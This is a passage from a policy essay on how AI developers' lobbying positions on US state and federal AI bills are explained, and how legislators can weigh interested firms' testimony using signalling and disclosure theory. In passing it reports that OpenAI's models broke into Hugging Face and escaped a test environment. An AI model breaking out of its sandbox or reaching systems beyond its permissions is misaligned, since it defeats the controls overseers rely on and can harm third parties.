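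All four disagreements within a layer involve Anthropic, which differed from both OpenAI and Google on SB 1047 and on pre-emption. The theory predicted Anthropic's position both times but was wrong about its two main competitors, so Anthropic's positions are weak evidence for a theory about closed-model developers.

The division had shifted by 2026. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers' safety frameworks. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill while three tech trade groups fought it. One of those groups, CCIA, has Google and Meta as members. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly from models, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to protect from any precedent for state regulation. A firm's specialisation may therefore matter as much as its layer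 in the supply chain, though two endorsements are weak evidence for this.

### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI has mainly sold access to closed models since 2023, but its view of regulation has changed at least twice. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models, according to Fortune (2025). That same year, the company lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. The AI Now Institute counted only fifteen months between Altman calling regulation "essential" and lobbying against a state safety provision.

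In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* speculates that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the new administration. This is plausible for 2025, but OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 while Joe Biden was president, so Donald Trump's return may have hardened its position but didn't start the change.

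OpenAI then moved back toward supporting regulation. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to add requirements to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. These would include evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had called a similar requirement disastrous, though how similar depends on who would control the evaluations.

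OpenAI also backed four California bills that day, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

Trump was president throughout 2025 and 2026, so a change of government can't explain this second move. The more obvious causes are OpenAI's own security failures and the growing number of state laws. OpenAI described the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". That fits Vormedal and Meckling's idea of strategic support.

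OpenAI's critics see its position as more calculated than that. One critic, who writes as jeanne-s, points out that in 2026 the company supported SB 3444, a state bill to shield developers from liability for critical harm. Theory predicted that closed-model developers would want such protection. The critic also calls OpenAI's habit of waiting for better regulation unfalsifiable, since the company could find fault with any actual proposal. That complaint was fair in 2025 but is less so now that OpenAI has endorsed particular bills, because outsiders can check whether it later tries to weaken them.

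### Meta's slower change

Meta changed its business more than OpenAI did. It stopped publishing the weights of its best models, so the theory predicts that it would become more supportive of testing rules and less committed to open weights.

The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's language put more emphasis on catastrophic risk after the company reshuffled its leadership in 2025, and that its safety framework covers more dangers than before. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of such risks, left that November. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's work on superintelligence, had written before joining that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors make biological weapons.

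Meta's lobbying has changed much less. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Meta also set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and it was among the first to sign the July letter on open weights. Lobbying may take longer to change than a release policy, or Meta's position may never have depended much on openness, since its advertising business gives it other reasons to want cheap AI and few state laws.

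### Rival explanations

The best evidence that leaders' beliefs affect corporate politics comes from outside AI. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find 9,917 public stances by 836 large companies on nine issues, including climate change, abortion and guns. Companies with more Democratic employees, executives and directors took more liberal stances. The link with directors' politics remained when the study compared each company with itself over time.

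This applies only partly to AI developers. Only 3% of the stances supported a policy by citing the company's interests, and safety rules are much closer to a developer's core business than abortion is. Still, beliefs are the most natural explanation for why Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions in 2024 and 2025, when they sold nearly the same product.

Google's stance is harder to predict from its leaders' beliefs, because those beliefs differ. Demis Hassabis compares the risks of AI to climate change, while Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google's lobbying on SB 1047 and pre-emption was closer to Pichai's view. A founder's fears also don't automatically become company policy. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from xAI on SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois bill.

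Conway and colleagues also found that companies speak most when an issue peaks in the news. That would help explain the companies' silences, which the theory predicts poorly. AMD had about the same interest in open models in 2024 as in 2026, but there was no prominent letter for it to sign until 2026.

Owning shares in an AI developer doesn't reliably predict that an investor will take the same side as the developer. Microsoft and OpenAI took the same side on all five rules on which both have a recorded position, but on each rule, so did most of the other companies that took a position. Google and Anthropic agreed on only two of four rules, and Amazon and Anthropic on two of three.

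Size explains a firm's stance even less well. Nvidia and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the chip export bills, though they spent similar amounts on their own federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 ($2.2 million and $2.1 million, according to Everything-PR).

All nine companies in the table are American, so it can't show whether nationality affects a company's stance. Adding Chinese developers wouldn't help much, because their public silence may not be voluntary. The Future of Life Institute cites a report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval.

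Relations with the government explain when firms changed their stances better than why those stances differ. According to Space War, Altman and Greg Brockman are among Trump's biggest donors, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the White House. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored the writings of seven AI executives and found that five had moved towards the rhetoric of technological supremacy, though it notes that a difference between two texts doesn't prove a change of conviction. But every American company faced the same administration, and Anthropic asked for binding rules in 2025 when OpenAI didn't.

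### What explains the misses

Six of the ten misses are OpenAI's and Google's positions on SB 1047, the EU's duties and pre-emption. All six date from before mid-2025, and the simple baseline predicts them correctly. At the time, both companies could still hope to avoid binding rules, so they had little reason to help write them. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit bill, and Google proposed yearly audits under a federally supervised regulator. This suggests that the theory describes closed-model developers better once they expect regulation.

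Three more predictions failed on open weights, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all declined to back a ban that would have hurt their competitors. The most likely shared reason is that they feared giving the government more power over models. The last failed prediction concerned Microsoft, which lobbied against the EU's duties. That would be surprising if Microsoft were only a cloud provider, but it also has its own models and a large investment in OpenAI.

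A firm's layer in the supply chain predicted its stance best when a rule could move a lot of money between firms, such as limits on chip exports or training. On training limits, developers took care not to fall behind their competitors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that every endorsement depended on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time.

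A firm's layer in the supply chain predicted its position on disclosure and testing rules least accurately. Little money is at stake in these rules, so a leader's beliefs, a trade association's habits or the political mood in Washington can easily outweigh the firm's commercial interest.

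## How policymakers should weigh testimony from interested firms

In the six policy fights, companies asked for less regulation in 25 of the 34 public positions they took. A legislator who hears another such request learns more about the company than about the rule. But companies know things about models, chips and data centres that no government knows, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and they find that the weight a firm's testimony deserves depends mostly on whether the listener can check what the firm says and knows what it wants.

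### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something the listener doesn't and whose claims the listener can't verify. They showed that such an adviser can convey only rough information, in effect reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. The listener can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

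The simplest version of their model, set out in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, is easy to apply to a safety rule. Suppose a regulator must choose how lenient a testing rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The right level depends on technical facts that only the firm knows, and every level is equally likely to be right. The regulator wants the right level, while the firm always wants a rule 10 points more lenient. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level it wants.

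If the regulator believed whatever number the firm gave, a firm that knew the right level was 50 but wanted 60 would say 60. A regulator who expected this would subtract 10, so the firm would say 70, and so on. The regulator therefore can't rely on the exact number the firm gives.

The firm can still credibly say whether the right level is below or above 30. A regulator who hears "below" chooses 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" chooses 65. A firm that knows the right level is 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from both choices, so it is indifferent between them. If the right level is lower than 30, the firm prefers 15, and if it is higher, the firm prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the firm's bias were only 2 points, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, it could convey nothing.

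If a firm would oppose any rule, whatever the facts, its opposition doesn't help policymakers decide whether to adopt one. But the firm may still be useful on questions where it has no stake. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller doesn't mind which one the buyer takes, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that dislikes all testing could probably give an honest answer about which of two tests would catch more dangerous behaviour, as long as both cost it about the same.

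The model assumes that the adviser knows the answer. AI developers often don't know how dangerous their own systems are, so even an honest firm may give a regulator a vague answer.

### Facts that a listener can check

Firms have much less room to mislead if they can hide facts but can't falsify them. Suppose ten developers test their models for help with biological weapons, and each gets a different whole-number safety score from 1 to 10. Officials can verify any score that a developer publishes. The developer with a 10 publishes it. Officials then assume that the silent ones average 5, so the developer with a 9 gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to the 8, the 7 and so on, until only the developer with a 1 is silent and officials can infer its score.

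Officials can rely on firms to disclose unfavorable test results only if they know the tests took place and assume the worst about any firm that says nothing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing witnesses. For a naive or badly informed one, competition among witnesses is generally not enough. Competition helps more when the witnesses' interests are sharply opposed, because one of them usually gains from revealing what the other would rather hide.

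People tend to be less suspicious of silence than disclosure theory requires. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, participants with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants without the information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Legislators rarely get such feedback, because they may vote on one major AI bill in a session and never find out what a witness left out.

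Hearing from more witnesses can leave policymakers worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when it is costly to disclose verifiable facts, each witness may disclose less because others might do it instead. When advice can't be verified, Lu (2017) supports choosing advisers with small and opposite biases, although even they would not reveal everything.

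### Advice against a firm's own interest

Biased advisers can be very useful when they say something unexpected. In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may sometimes do best to seek advice that leans the way they already lean. This is because, as Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing*, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

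Suppose an official thinks a proposed rule is equally likely to be good or bad for the public. A firm that the rule would hurt opposes 90% of good rules and 95% of bad ones. In this invented example, the firm mostly follows its interest and pays a little attention to the merits.

The firm opposes 90 of 100 good rules and 95 of 100 bad ones. A rule it opposes therefore has a 90/185, or about 49%, chance of being good, so the official learns almost nothing from its opposition. The firm supports only 10 of the good rules and 5 of the bad ones, so a rule it supports has a 10/15, or about 67%, chance of being good.

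All of this depends on knowing the firm's interest. The table below starts from the same even odds and changes only the firm.

| The firm | Chance the rule is good if the firm opposes it | Chance the rule is good if the firm supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule hurts it. It opposes 90% of good rules and 95% of bad ones | 49% | 67% |
| The rule helps it. It supports 95% of good rules and 90% of bad ones | 33% | 51% |
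| Four-in-five chance that it is the firm in the first row, one-in-five that it is the firm in the second | 48% | 55% |
| The rule hurts it, but it cares more about the merits. It opposes 60% of good rules and 95% of bad ones | 39% | 89% |

Even a one-in-five chance that the firm secretly gains from the rule removes most of the value of its support, which now raises the official's belief to only 55%. This is because firms that gain from a rule nearly always support it, so they account for a large share of the support an official sees.

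In AI policy, it is often hard to tell who gains from a rule. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which their supplier Nvidia opposed, but the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips. Amodei's proposals for training limits would bind Anthropic, but whether they would hurt it more than its competitors depends on which models the final text covers. Officials therefore can't assume a firm is advising against its own interest just because it supports a rule that would apply to it.

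Firms can also take surprising positions strategically. If officials give extra weight to companies that ask for regulation, a company can ask for a law that it expects to fail, as OpenAI may have done in 2024, or back a mild bill to prevent a stricter one. Support counts for more when the bill has been drafted and a decision is near. Anthropic sent Governor Newsom its cautious approval of SB 1047 about a month before his veto, when it might have influenced whether the bill became law.

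### Long lists of signatures

Suppose ten firms like the one in the first row of the table all oppose a rule. If the official counts each firm's opposition as separate evidence, their estimate of the chance that the rule is good falls to 37%. With 100 firms, it falls below 1%.

That would be a serious error if the firms all objected for the same reason. When a rule raises the price of something that 100 companies buy, one company's opposition makes the other 99 easy to predict. If they would all take the same side whatever the rule's merits, the official should stay at 50%. If they all follow one firm whose position depends slightly on the merits, the 100 signatures provide no more evidence than that firm's alone, and the official should move only to 49%.

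Each signature on a joint letter usually adds some evidence, though less than an independent opinion would, since companies know different things and some would refuse to sign a letter they thought was wrong. The letter on open-weight models had more than 270 signatories, but most of them gain when models are cheap. The number of different interests among the signatories is more informative than the number of names, and early signatures are more informative than late ones.

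Signatures on letters in favour of regulation aren't all independent evidence either. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and some of them know a lot about the risks, but many of them work together, read the same research and hold shares in the same few firms.

### How much evidence companies offer

Officials could discount the conclusions in company comments and still use the evidence, if there is enough of it. Tran and colleagues measured how much evidence comments contain by using a language model to extract citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets (agency files on proposed rules or requests for information). They then compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length and for differences among dockets and organisations. In a test on hand-labelled comments, this method found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format.

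A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources other commenters cited in comments of the same length, as a multiple of the business figure.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
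| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Universities and government bodies differed from businesses in how much they cited law, and trade associations differed from businesses in how much they cited research, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations relied much more on law and government documents, perhaps because companies describe their experience and associations make the case in the terms that agencies use.

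Tran and colleagues counted citations without judging whether the sources were good or relevant, so their results don't show that business comments are worth half as much as the others. A chip company that describes a problem in its own factory, for example, may have nothing to cite. Because the business category includes every kind of company, the study also can't show whether frontier developers cite more or less than the firms that use their models.

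Businesses, like many other commenters, cited their own work. About 56% of the 779 commenters in that part of the study did so at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, which contradicts the statement in the study's discussion section that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. That comparison is based on only 117 business citations.

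None of this shows how officials used the evidence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Another study, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

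### Comments from groups that companies fund

Charities and research groups are a less useful alternative to company testimony if the companies fund them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the foundations of large American corporations. In the year after a grant, the charity was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. For about 10% of the average firm's comments, a group that the firm had recently funded commented on the same rule.

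Charities that had recently received a grant also wrote comments closer in content to the donor's than other charities did, or than they themselves did at other times. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the donor's comment.

One explanation is that charities change their views for money. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, for example, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". A more innocent explanation is that firms find charities that already agree with them and help them speak. Bertrand and colleagues can't fully separate the two. They point out that the innocent version can still mislead an official who doesn't know about the grant, because the official will assume an independent group cared enough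 to write.

The practice may be widespread. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by Bertrand and three of the same co-authors, estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may have political motives, which would be about two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave each year.

These data end before the fights over frontier AI, so they can't show how common this is in those fights, but some of the connections are public, such as Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action. Officials have good reason to take a group seriously when it disagrees with its donors, as Brookings did over the GAIN AI Act. A group that always agrees with its donors may be just as honest, but officials have less evidence of its honesty.

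### Too much information, and disclosure that backfires

Regulators can also receive more material than they can use. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that participants have an incentive to supply too much because Congress and the courts have failed to make anyone filter what reaches an agency. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and companies can usually afford to write more than anyone else.

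The request for advice on the AI Action Plan drew 10,068 replies. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 42 full working weeks to read them. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the replies.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. But they compared comments of equal length, so their main result can't rule out an advantage from writing longer comments or more of them. The result also doesn't cover private meetings, where companies probably have a greater advantage.

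The usual remedy for biased advice is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, observes that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. But experiments have found two problems with it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that listeners generally don't discount biased advice enough, even after a disclosure. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may also exaggerate more than before, because they feel they have given fair warning and because they can inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, tests both mechanisms.

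Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is often unintentional. Huang may sincerely believe that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated, and Amodei may sincerely believe that it isn't, which would make their testimony harder to discount than a deliberate lie.

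Firms should still disclose their interests, since the calculations above are impossible without that information, but a line of disclosure at the top of a statement isn't enough by itself. Sometimes it is better to remove the conflict. American regulation separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms, for example, and a similar rule could stop a company that sells consulting services to an AI developer from auditing that developer's models.

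### A procedure for hearings and comments

Committee staff could begin by separating a firm's factual claims from its predictions and recommendations, because each needs a different check. Here is how that would work for four statements from the recent disputes.

| Statement | Kind | Who gains if officials accept it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: nobody is smuggling its chips into China | Fact | Nvidia, which would avoid a duty to track chips | Customs records and criminal cases |
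| Anthropic: DeepSeek's R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons | Fact | Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek | Government evaluators repeat the test |
| OpenAI: companies might leave California because of state AI laws | Prediction | Developers that the laws would bind | What developers did after earlier state laws |
| Amodei: developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones | Recommendation | Depends on which models the wait covers | Work out who gains under each possible text |

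The Justice Department's indictments showed that Nvidia's claim was wrong. Legislators could have asked earlier what Nvidia had done to check. A company that says it has seen no evidence of a problem should have to explain how thoroughly it looked for one.

When a firm makes a factual claim, officials should ask for the supporting data in a form that someone else can check. If a developer cites a safety test, officials need the method, the model version, and the results of any similar tests the developer left out. The developer may have a good reason to refuse, since some results could help criminals, but it can then show them to government staff with security clearance. If it won't do that either, officials should assume that the missing results are unfavourable.

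Every witness and commenter should also fill in a short public record of interests. It would list the layers of the supply chain in which the firm earns money, its large shareholdings, its main suppliers and customers, and the advocacy groups, think tanks and trade associations it funds. Amazon's record would list a cloud business, its own chips and models, and a projected 14.7% stake in Anthropic. Groups that comment as independent experts would list their corporate donors. As the experiments on disclosure suggest, before staff read a firm's statement, they should use the record to work out what the firm would say if it cared only about profit.

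A prediction based on the firm's layer alone is not good enough for weighing testimony. It was right for 17 of 18 positions taken outside the closed-model layer, but for only 7 of 16 within it. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, staff need to look at the particular rule and how much it would cost each competitor.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies face legal penalties if they mislead investors about something important, so their securities filings are a useful check on what they tell legislators. If a company warns a committee that an audit rule would cost it $500 million a year, but doesn't mention the risk in its annual report or its remarks to shareholders, staff can ask which account is right.

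According to Anthropic's 2026 listing documents, the company must pay cloud providers much of the $475 billion it has promised even if demand falls. A legal cap on computing could therefore leave it paying for capacity that it wasn't allowed to use. A legislator should know this when Amodei argues for limits based on what models can do rather than on how much computing they use.

The same documents count in Anthropic's favour on another point, since they seem to have given investors the same conditions for slowing down that Amodei gave the public. A firm that gives both audiences the same account is less likely to be telling each what it wants to hear, though the account may still be wrong.

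Remarks to investors were also revealing in the fight over the GAIN AI Act, when executives at Microsoft and Amazon described a shortage of power more than of chips. Nvidia's forecast assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips in China, so the company would struggle to argue that tighter controls would cut its revenue in the next quarter, though it could still argue that they would reduce its sales later.

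Filings are also slanted. Lawyers tend to list almost every risk they can think of, so a warning that regulation might hurt the business is weak evidence that it would. A company about to sell shares also wants to look profitable and responsible. The most useful parts are specific details about contracts, customers, shareholdings and spending, because they help officials work out the firm's interest without asking the firm.

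### Opposed witnesses and independent experts

A committee should try to hear from firms that would gain and firms that would lose from the same rule. This is easy on chip exports, because Nvidia and Anthropic disagree and each has a reason to point out mistakes in the other's evidence. It was much harder on open-weight models, because all nine large companies scored earlier took the same public side. A committee would have had to find opposing witnesses outside the industry, such as specialists in biological weapons.

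Firms that disagree about regulation can still share interests. Nvidia and Anthropic might both like the public to pay for testing, and neither gains much from pointing out that it could pay for the tests itself. The truth also may not lie between the two firms' positions. If one company rates a risk at 80 out of 100 and the other rates it at 20, an official who settles on 50 has let the companies determine the answer and given both a reason to exaggerate next time.

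Governments need people who can evaluate firms' claims. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with funding that doesn't depend on the industry. Company influence over which problems get onto the agenda came up in 15 of their 17 interviews, and industry influence over academic research came up in ten. University scientists are therefore not automatically independent, so the record of interests should also cover their grants and consulting work.

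The cost of hiring specialists to check the companies would be modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend about $30 million a year on federal lobbying, based on their spending in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for 100 specialists for a year, at a full cost of $300,000 each. Some would leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they had been checking, so an agency would also need rules about how soon they could do so.

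Independent tests can settle questions that testimony can't. The American and British tests of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July 2026, for example, were more useful than another letter from either side would have been. Expert staff would also improve the testimony, because firms have less reason to inflate their numbers when they expect someone to check them.

### The risks of discounting too much

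Officials who distrust companies too much will lose information they can't get elsewhere. Outsiders could not have learned on their own how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, and only developers can measure how fast AI is speeding up their own research. Wei and colleagues, who write about the danger of industry influence, still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. Officials can get much of what companies know through inspectors, incident reports and legal powers to demand documents, without committing themselves to the companies' recommendations.

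Discounting firms' testimony heavily can also discourage candour. Suppose two developers find the same dangerous flaw in their models and only one publishes it. If legislators call that company reckless, or dismiss its warning as a sales pitch, the other will conclude that it was right to keep quiet. Mandatory incident reports reduce this problem because they apply to both. A record of each firm's past claims and how they turned out would also help. In the table of invented firms above, support from the company that cared more about the merits raised the official's belief to 89% instead of 67%. A company has to earn that kind of influence over many statements, and it will try only if someone keeps track of whether they were right.

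An argument that serves a company's interest can still be correct. Brookings said the GAIN AI Act didn't define a backlog clearly, which anyone can confirm by reading the bill. David Sacks said the fixed costs of Amodei's plan would favour big laboratories, and anyone can compare those costs with the cost of training a frontier model. Officials need to discount only the claims they can't check. They need to treat accusations of regulatory capture the same way, since Wei and colleagues point out that some of the companies making them seem to be serving their own interests.

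Judging each argument on its merits is not enough, because companies choose which arguments to make. A committee may receive six sound objections to a bill and no sound defence of it only because nobody had the money to write one. The committee's staff should assign someone to look for the missing arguments before the vote.
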